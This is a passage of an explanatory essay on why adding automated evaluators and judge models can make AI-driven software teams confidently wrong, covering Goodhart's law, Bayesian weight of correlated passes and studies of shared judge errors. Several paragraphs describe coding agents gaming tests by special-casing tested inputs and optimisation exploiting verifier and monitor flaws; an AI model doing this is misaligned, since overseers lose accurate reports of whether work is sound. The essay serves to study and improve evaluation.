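# Why adding more automated evaluations can make an AI-driven system more confidently wrong

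## Automated evaluators and the argument about adding more of them

An automated evaluator is any procedure that scores work, or passes or fails it, without a person deciding. Software tests, which programmers have used for decades, are one example. Evaluators matter more now because AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and act on the results over many steps, write code faster than people can read it. A team that cannot read all the code has to rely on its evaluators, and when a fault gets past them, the team usually adds another.

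According to one argument, adding more evaluators can backfire. Each addition may raise the team's confidence more than it raises the share of work that is correct, and under some conditions confidence may rise while that share falls. The team is then confidently wrong, meaning it thinks its work is much more likely to be correct than it is.

### One task, from request to merge

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a small example task in which a coding agent has to fix a web application that lets people log in when the password field is empty.

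An engineer types a description of the fault. The agent finds the login routine, changes it and runs the project's tests, short programs that call the code with chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones. One test submits an empty password and another submits no password value, and the routine should refuse both. If either test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and tries again. Once both pass, it opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase. A judge model (a language model that grades the output of another model or agent) comments on the change, and the agent revises it until no objections remain. The pull request then reaches a gate, a point in the workflow where an evaluator's result decides whether work is accepted. Every check has passed, so the change is merged and reaches users in the next release.

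Some teams already work much like this. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a group at OpenAI built over five months without any hand-written code. Three engineers, later seven, directed the company's Codex agents, which produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. The agents reviewed their own changes, asked other agents to review them too, and kept revising until all of those reviewers approved. People could review a pull request but did not have to. The agents also wrote the tests, the evaluation software and the review comments, so Codex produced both the work and most of the checks on it. The team kept few checks that could block a change, because waiting delays a lot of work in such a fast system. It reasoned that mistakes could easily be corrected later, which is sensible for mistakes that somebody notices.

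### Kinds of evaluator, and why teams add them

Tests run the work and check the result, as the empty-password test does. Fixed rules check the work against a pattern, usually without running it. For example, a security scanner might flag any line that writes a password to a log file. A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a judge model checks one by one. For the login task, one criterion might be that the error message does not reveal whether the username exists. A judge model can also work without a rubric, for instance by picking the better of two versions of the patch.

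Code-based evaluators are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to fail valid work that takes an unexpected form. Judge models handle open-ended work better, but they cost more, vary from run to run and, according to Anthropic, need calibration against human graders. In *AI Evals*, a guide based on their teaching of several thousand engineers and product managers, Husain and Shankar recommend using code wherever it can settle the question. For example, if an assistant should have saved a new contact, a program can query the database and confirm that there is exactly one matching record. But it takes judgement to decide whether a support agent handed a frustrated customer to a human at the right moment.

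There are good reasons to add evaluators. Anthropic says that teams without them wait for complaints, create new faults when they fix old ones, and cannot tell a real decline from noise. Teams can turn a failure that a user reports into a test case, which guards against its return. Judge models can assess qualities that code cannot check, at a scale human graders cannot match. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) attributes the spread of judge models to the cost of human evaluation. Lopopolo's team turned review comments and user-facing bugs into documentation or tooling, and when documentation fell short, they put the rule into code.

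Some practitioners do not recommend an evaluator for every failure. Husain and Shankar advise fixing the prompt first and saving judge models for problems that persist, mostly because each judge needs more than a hundred labelled examples and weekly upkeep. They also say that off-the-shelf scores for traits such as "helpfulness" create false confidence when teams treat them as measures of quality.

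### The argument in five premises

The oldest part of the argument comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary management that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes this original statement of Goodhart's law. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities.

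The law concerns what happens to a measure under pressure. It does not settle whether several measures together would hold up better than one, which is what a team hopes for when it adds an evaluator. The fuller argument runs:

1. A pass is evidence of sound work only so far as faulty work passes less often than sound work.
2. Automated evaluators share errors, so the assurance from their separate passes does not multiply.
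3. Once a score has consequences, people and agents change the work to raise it, and the evaluator's errors are often the cheapest route.
4. Each new evaluator adds errors to exploit and draws effort away from whatever no evaluator measures.
5. People and gates read the number of passes as confidence.

Therefore, adding evaluators can raise confidence faster than correctness, or raise it while correctness falls.

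Suppose the agent's patch refuses an empty password but still accepts a single space. Both tests pass, as they would for a correct patch, so they can't distinguish the two. A pass given to faulty work is a false pass, and the more often false passes occur, the less weight a pass deserves. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a paper on code repair by agents, cites EvalPlus, an earlier project that enlarged the test set of a standard coding benchmark and showed that a small visible suite can overestimate correctness. The extra tests corrected the problem there, which is a fair reason to doubt that adding evaluators is generally harmful.

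A second evaluator helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If two evaluators each pass one faulty patch in ten and err independently, one faulty patch in a hundred gets past both, but if they err on the same patches, one in ten still does. Anthropic defends layered evaluation with the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every layer has holes that other layers cover. But its layers include production monitoring and human review, and automated evaluators alone are less varied. In the login case, they could easily have a shared blind spot, a kind of fault that every evaluator in the set lets through. The engineer's description mentions an empty field, the tests check for an empty field, and the judge model reads the same description, so the tests and the judge could both miss a password of one space. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that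 the errors of judge models overlapped so much that the best single judge outperformed the panel.

Scores begin to affect a system when someone uses them to train a model, choose between versions or decide whether to merge code. An agent that retries until its tests pass is applying optimisation pressure, meaning search directed at raising a score. If the tests check that a login routine refuses two particular inputs, the agent can pass by repairing the routine or by adding a line that refuses only those two. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites work reporting that coding agents have special-cased tested inputs in this way. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a search keeps whatever scores well. According to *Veritas* (2026), the loop optimises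 any flaw in its verifier.

People also look for loopholes in evaluations. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) describes a competition for AI systems that outline brain tumours on scans and mark where the outline is uncertain. A safety metric that only penalised labelling healthy tissue as tumour would have favoured a system that never reported a tumour. The organisers closed that loophole and others before the launch. Participants then had an incentive to find new ones, and the organisers revised the metric again for the following year. Gal advises assuming from the start that somebody will try to game the evaluation.

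Whether such patching helps depends on what new weaknesses each patch introduces. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on training, considers backing up a simple verifier with a learned reward model and a monitor that reads the trained model's written reasoning. According to the essay, this would catch a lot of obvious cheating. But the three together form a new reward function, and training optimizes against it just as it did against the old one. The attack surface is the set of all points at which a score can rise without the work getting better, and a new evaluator can enlarge this set even while removing an old point from it.

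The effect of adding an evaluator depends on how the results are combined. Anthropic describes gates that require every evaluator to pass and gates that require a weighted total to reach a threshold. If every evaluator must pass, adding one can only shrink the set of accepted patches. With a weighted total, high marks for tidy comments might make up for a weak repair. Coverage is the share of important qualities that at least one evaluator measures. Even under the stricter rule, if coverage is incomplete, an agent with a limited budget that works through ten measured criteria may have little left for the unmeasured ones, such as whether the login page still works with a screen reader.

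Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes the main purpose of an evaluation suite as "unshakeable confidence" that a change has not made an agent worse. Husain and Shankar suggest reporting a single "pass-all" rate, the share of examples that pass every check, and basing release decisions on such a rate for the most serious checks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing pipelines either treat a judge model's output as the truth or apply rough corrections to it. These descriptions of design and practice make it plausible that an engineer who sees five passed checks feels surer than one who sees two, but none of them measures engineers' confidence.

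The conclusion combines a mild claim, that adding evaluators can make a team more overconfident, with a stronger one, that it can also make the work worse. These claims need different premises. Suppose 90% of merged patches are sound and the team believes 95% are. A new evaluator raises the true share to 91% and the team's estimate to 99%. The work has improved, but the team's error has grown from 5 percentage points to 8. Weak evidence, shared errors and a habit of counting passes are enough to cause this. For the share of sound patches to fall, the evaluators generally have to affect the work itself, either through gaming or by drawing effort away from unmeasured qualities. The exception is a gate that rejects sound work more often than faulty work, which would make the merged code worse by selection alone.

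### Two claims that sound similar

The evidence does not support a case against evaluation. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), adding a judge-model stage to a security verifier built on fixed checks cut the share of wrong verdicts from 2.46% to 1.32% on cases with known answers. Gradient Flow's 2026 newsletter *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common*, which draws on one company's account of its own risk testing, argues that most of the organisations behind the year's AI incidents had evaluations of some kind and were right to run them, but wrongly assumed that together they gave a full picture of the risk.

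The argument about adding more evaluators applies even when each one is decent on its own, so it also differs from the complaint that one bad evaluator gives bad results. The obvious remedy for a bad evaluator is to repair it. Anthropic reports a case in which its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research results, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%.

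The CORE-Bench error also made good work look bad. *Veritas* found the same tendency in AI-written verifiers, which mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. Mistaken rejections waste effort, and an agent forced to satisfy the verifier may spoil good code. But only false passes directly make a team confident in faulty work.

The five premises need separate tests because they are different kinds of claims. A pass is evidence of good work only to the extent that faulty work fails more often than good work, which follows from probability and holds everywhere. How far evaluators share errors depends on how a team builds them and what information they use. Gaming depends on how strongly something optimizes for the score and how much of the evaluator it can see. A new evaluator may close more routes to gaming than it opens, and an agent with time to spare need not neglect anything to satisfy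 it. The habit of counting passes is the easiest of the five to change. Husain and Shankar tell teams to run each judge model on examples that a person has already labelled, and to record how many of the known failures it catches and how many good outputs it wrongly flags. Those two rates are more useful than the number of passes.

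## How much a passed check should raise confidence

The two rates that Husain and Shankar recommend recording are enough to calculate how much evidence a pass provides. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that sound work passes divided by the chance that faulty work passes. If an evaluator passes 95% of sound changes and 37% of faulty ones, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.37, or about 2.6. An evaluator that passes everything has a ratio of 1, so its passes provide no evidence that the work is sound.

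The weight acts on odds, meaning the probability that the work is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty. Suppose 80% of an agent's changes are sound before anyone checks them, which makes the odds 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × evidential weight

One pass raises the odds that a change is sound from 4 to about 10.3, a probability of 91.1%. If only half of an agent's changes are sound, the same pass raises the probability to just 72%.

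*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, proves that each further pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, provided the evaluators err independently. In its example, a solver is right 55% of the time, and each verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so each pass multiplies the odds by 4. Five passes in a row bring the probability that the answer is correct above 99.9%. The best argument for stacking evaluators is therefore that a few mediocre ones can give strong assurance if their errors are independent.

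Confidence can be high after a pass even when the pass was weak evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) models software testing with made-up numbers. Correct systems pass the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect ones 33.07% of the time. A system that passes is 99.49% likely to be correct, but it was already about 98.5% likely before the tests. The weight of the evidence, which is the ratio of the two pass rates, is only about 3, which the paper calls "rather poor". Also requiring good evidence that the specification is testable lowers the pass rate of incorrect systems to 13.33% and raises the weight to about 7.5. Improving that one check does nearly as much as adding a second, independent check as good as the original, which would bring the combined weight to about 9.

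### When passes can be multiplied

Evaluators are independent here if passing one doesn't make a faulty change more likely to pass another, and wrongful rejection by one doesn't make a sound change more likely to be rejected by another. The login patch that accepts a single space violates the first condition because it passes both tests for the same reason.

Running the same check several times does not solve the problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the formula for unanimous repeated checks and warns that different random seeds do not make the checks independent. Some work is hard to judge on every run, and a checker that misinterprets the task may do so every time. Aksu also proves that if several verifiers look at the same evidence, no combination of them can beat the best possible decision from that evidence. Another judge model given the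 same task description and code may correct a misreading, but it can't supply a requirement that the description leaves out.

If a team does not know how much its evaluators overlap, there can be large uncertainty about how much confidence their combined results justify. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two arguments that each justify 49% confidence in a claim. Together, the arguments justify about 74% confidence if they are independent, 49% if they cover exactly the same concerns, and 98% if they cover entirely different ones.

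### A worked example with a blind spot

The following example uses invented figures. As before, 80% of changes are sound. A sound change has a 95% chance of passing each evaluator, independently of the others. One in ten of the faulty changes falls in a blind spot that all the evaluators share, so it passes every one. The remaining faulty changes each have a 30% chance of passing each evaluator, again independently.

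A team that measures any one evaluator on faulty work will find a false-pass rate of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. That measurement is correct. The team then assumes independence and multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.37 for every pass. The correct weight of k passes together is

0.95ᵏ / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ᵏ)

because the blind spot contributes the same 0.1 however many evaluators there are. The table compares the two calculations and shows how many changes out of 1,000 pass every evaluator.

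| Passes | Team's estimate | True probability | Sound changes passing | Faulty changes passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 760 | 74 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 652 | 21 |
| 10 | 99.998% | 96.0% | 479 | 20 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 93.5% | 287 | 20 |
| 45 | almost 100% | 79.9% | 80 | 20 |

The gap between the stated and the true probability measures how overconfident the team is. It is zero after one pass, 2.6 percentage points after four and 4 points after ten. Among changes with ten passes, the team expects about one in 50,000 to be faulty, but the true rate is one in 25, about 2,000 times higher.

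To find the mistake, the team has to count how many known faults get past all the evaluators together. Measuring each evaluator separately would not reveal it, however carefully that was done. If four evaluators were independent, about 4 of 200 faulty changes would pass all four, but in the example about 21 do. This test works only if the 200 faults include some from the blind spot, which somebody must have found by other means, such as user complaints or human review.

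*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a more cautious way to combine passes. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that the reviewer will tolerate. For a 5% risk, the score has to reach 20. In the example, four passes would be enough if q were 37% for every check. But q should take account of the passes that have already happened. The score can then never exceed 10, because a tenth of faulty changes pass every check, so these evaluators alone could never justify acceptance at the 5% level.

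The size of the blind spot matters a great deal and varies by task. In the example, it contains 2% of all changes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four language models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 4 of 198 hard science questions, also about 2%, excluding two cases where the grader was at fault. In each of the four, the models shared a mistaken convention or rule of thumb. They never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems. The models were answering questions, not checking code, so these rates are only a rough guide to what is plausible for evaluators.

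### Why the true figure falls

The reason the true probability stops rising is clear, but the reason it falls even though every check passes is less obvious.

The first four evaluators remove most of the faulty changes that they can detect. Of the faulty changes that remain, 93% lie in the blind spot. A fifth evaluator would pass 95.2% of the remaining faulty changes but only 95% of the sound ones, so from then on each pass is slight evidence against the change. In the table, evaluators 5 to 20 remove about one more faulty change and 365 sound ones. The faulty share of what passes grows because the checks reject some sound changes but none of the faulty ones in the blind spot.

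The proportion of accepted work that is sound falls, but the number of faulty changes that get through doesn't rise. A team that cares only about that number loses only time and good work. The example assumes that the agent submits each change once. An agent that keeps editing until it passes will get some of the rejected sound work accepted, but its repeated attempts can also raise the false-pass rate.

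The fall depends on assumptions that may not hold. If sound work never failed, the weight of many passes would level off at 10, and the true probability at about 97.6%. Both would also level off if the evaluators all rejected the same sound changes, such as those written in an unusual style, because later evaluators would reject no additional sound work. And if changes in the blind spot passed each evaluator only 90% of the time, every extra pass would still help a little. In all three cases, the team that multiplies the weights of the passes together is still overconfident.

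Automated checks do reject sound work in practice, as the CORE-Bench grader and the AI-written verifiers in *Veritas* did. Faulty work in a check's blind spot may pass even more reliably than sound work, but that would have to be measured. It seems most likely for conventional-looking code that misses a requirement nobody wrote down.

### Unanimous evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same kind of effect in laboratory tests, witness identifications and cryptography. Its first example is a hypothetical Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element found in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.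 If every result is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five tests, then falls back towards 50% with further tests, because an unbroken run of positives is more typical of a contaminated pot than of an ordinary British one.

Their example of a police line-up works in the same way. They assume, based on an earlier experiment, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is flawed, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%.

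This happens only if all the observations share a hidden failure that makes agreement more likely than it is when the procedure works and leaves the results uninformative. Gunn and colleagues point out that if contaminated pots still gave slightly different results by origin, confidence would dip and then climb towards certainty. Where confidence ends up depends on which cases the failure affects. The failures they model affect both hypotheses equally, so confidence returns to its starting point. A blind spot contains only faulty work, so the true figure in the software example drops below the 80% prior.

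In a cryptographic example from Gunn and colleagues, confidence levels off without falling. The Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers always accepts a prime, and each round accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. In theory, 64 rounds reduce the risk of a false pass to one in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion after a month in memory, more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Further rounds don't reduce the risk of such an error, but error-correcting memory removes nearly all of it.

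The objections mostly concern whether the mathematics describes real cases. A post on the Statistical Modeling blog, which borrows the paper's title, *Too good to be true*, objects that the paper contains no data on actual line-ups and suggests that its conclusion may depend on an assumption of independence. This is largely fair. The error rates for a properly run line-up come from an experiment, but the 1% and 90% figures are assumptions, and Gunn and colleagues accept that a model with many degrees of bias could behave differently. One commenter doubts that police ever have enough witnesses for the effect to matter, but a software team can add a tenth evaluator in an afternoon. Another commenter notes that a striking feature such as blond hair is enough to make witnesses agree mistakenly, even if nothing goes wrong. The word "empty" in the login task could mislead tests and judge models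 in much the same way.

Gunn and colleagues also discuss a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant if the judges unanimously found him guilty. (A commenter on the blog disputes this reading and thinks the passage means that a case should stay open to new evidence.) In their model, a few dissenting judges make a guilty verdict more credible because they show that the proceedings were not rigged. Similarly, in the software example, a change that passes nine evaluators out of ten is 99.99% likely to be sound, compared with 96.0% for one that passes all ten, because a single failure proves that the change is outside the blind spot. This does not justify accepting changes that fail tests, because the result requires evaluators that reject sound work at random, whereas in practice a failed test often identifies a real fault.

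*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies panels of medical language models. When eight answers are identical, the level of agreement can't distinguish correct unanimous votes from wrong ones. The paper's method therefore compares the reasons behind the answers, then retrieves evidence against the shared answer to see whether the models keep that answer.

### Safety cases with two lines of argument

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have long faced a similar question. They present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Some standards suggest supporting it with two different lines of argument, or "legs", such as a logical proof and statistical testing.

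Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled how much confidence a second leg, or line of argument, adds to the claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the program meets its written specification. In the testing leg, they run the program many times and use an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is right. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any system passes verification if the specification is wrong, and that any system passes testing if the oracle is wrong.

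For one set of assumed expert beliefs, confidence in the claim starts at 80.01%. A successful verification proof alone raises it to 96.59%, and 10,006 trials without a failure alone raise it to 99.9627%. Both successes together raise it to only 96.71%, which leaves almost 90 times as much doubt as the successful trials alone.

This happens because a successful proof makes the expert more suspicious of the specification. The expert expects fewer than 1% of systems built to a correct specification to be completely free of failures, so a successful proof is surprising unless the specification is wrong, in which case every system would pass. Adding the proof to the tests raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. It also makes the 10,006 clean trials weaker evidence that the system is reliable, because the expert believes that a wrong specification very probably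 comes with a wrong oracle, which would have passed every trial whatever the system was like.

Littlewood and Wright found this case by searching numerically through possible beliefs, and they doubt that some of the values are realistic, particularly the initial near-certainty that the specification is correct. They don't say whether experts judging real systems would ever be in this situation. The pessimistic assumptions may also cause part of the effect.

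With other beliefs in the same model, the second leg is useful. In one case, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding clean tests to a supportive proof lowered confidence. For the stricter claim that a system never fails, they proved that clean tests cannot lower confidence, because such a system never fails a test. The same reason stops the fall in the software example.

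### Whether more evidence can do harm

A result in decision theory seems to rule out harm from extra evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent decision maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence.

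The theorem is compatible with everything above because it concerns the average quality of decisions, not whether confidence goes up. A team that knew about the blind spot would lower its estimate as the passes mounted and make better decisions as a result. But the theorem assumes that gathering evidence takes no resources and doesn't change the work, and that the decision maker interprets the evidence correctly and is free to act on it. A team that multiplies dependent passes as if they were independent misinterprets the evidence.

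A strict gate can also make poor use of the evidence. In the software example, a gate that requires a change to pass all ten evaluators accepts 499 of every thousand changes, 20 of them faulty. It blocks another 252 that fail exactly one evaluator, almost all of which are sound.

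## Why different evaluators make the same mistakes

A gate with ten evaluators gives strong assurance only if the evaluators make different mistakes. Teams often seek this variety by using judge models from several companies, but researchers who test these models side by side find that the models fail on many of the same items. A large panel can provide little more information than two independent judges.

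### What independence means

Two judges err independently only if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If judge A passes 10% of all faulty patches but 60% of the faulty patches that judge B passed, then A repeats most of B's mistakes, and consulting A as well as B adds little.

Judges from different suppliers may not be independent, because the companies may have trained them on much the same text. Accuracy doesn't guarantee independence either, since two judges that are each right 95% of the time may share every error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that raw agreement is also a poor test of independence. On yes-or-no questions, two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the answers, mostly because both are right.

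The classic argument for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and about 98% with 25. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

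Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that the jury theorem's two premises, competence and independence, are in tension. Suppose, for example, that a task description is misleading and each judge has a 60% chance of misreading it. Even if the judges' errors on that task are independent, a majority of nine would be wrong 73% of the time. Across all tasks, each judge may be right far more often than not, but their errors would not be independent because they cluster on the misleading tasks.

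### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine models as judges. They came from seven families, included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

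On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 is the value expected if the errors were independent and 1 means that both judges err on exactly the same items. Kohli converted this figure into an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the correlated ones.

The formula comes from survey sampling. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is that of a single judge multiplied by (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. For n independent judges, the multiplier is 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

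effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. As the number of judges k grows, the result approaches 1/r, which is about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same average correlation could never match three independent ones. Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran a different panel of 32 models on the same three datasets. The formula gave the panel 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges had. The count depends on the purpose. When the aim was to reproduce how human opinion divides on each item, and not just the majority answer, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels.

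The table shows how much the overlap reduces accuracy. It includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
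| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which each judge keeps its usual pattern of errors but makes those errors independently of the other judges. The judges' shared trouble with hard items explains little of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, account for only 6.8% of it, or 13.5% with finer difficulty bands.

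Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected error rate on such items would have been about 0.02%.

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. Weaker judges that share errors can outvote a better one, and dropping any one of six particular judges would have raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. More elaborate ways of combining the votes made little difference. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for judges with independent errors on any dataset. Weighting the judges by their error correlations closed 21% of the gap on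 RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

Ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by the same formula, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors people, because the majority view of the same hundred people defined the correct answer. Some of the models' errors were also defensible. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the model panel's answer. But ambiguity is not the main cause of the overlap in the models' errors. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the models still had only 2.67 effective votes.

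Two other studies support the diagnosis. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61% at marking answers right or wrong, just 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests whether correlation can predict the accuracy of panels made up of a single model. On two datasets, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 and 9 percentage points. Correcting for the measured correlation reduced the typical error to less than 1 point.

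### Where the shared errors come from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared errors. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, against 33%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader.

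Shared origins explain part of the overlap. In the HuggingFace data, after allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this trend, since good models that agree on the right answer would all be marked wrong.

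The trend is a problem for teams that pick one strong judge from each company. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. In the full panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The most obvious explanation is training data, because the major developers all train on large parts of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures explain correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, but it does not test these explanations against each other. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome,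 so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or bias.

The evidence about training methods is somewhat better. Goel and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, make more similar errors, and that using a different architecture may not be enough to make the errors varied again. They describe this analysis as preliminary. The direct test would be to train models on different data and then compare their errors, but no experiment described here does this.

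Models may also make the same mistakes because developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. This could explain why Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce its influence, and still found that errors become more similar as models improve.

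Shared prompts seem to matter less than one might expect. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' output more random, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But in each of these trials, all nine judges received the same prompt. Li and colleagues came closer to testing variety by changing the order of the options for one judge at a time. That judge's answers changed, but in 86 of 91 comparisons they stayed more closely tied to the other judges' answers than they would have after random changes of the same size. Neither experiment gave the judges different information about the task, so neither shows what happens when all the evaluators depend on one incomplete description.

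### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method's reliability estimates assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed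 together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates implied only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer handled only one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce these faults. The original experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the method never works.

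Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification and 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

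Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Most of this gain came from outvoting rare, severe faults. One program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs could overrule it. But voting could not remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

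### When panels help

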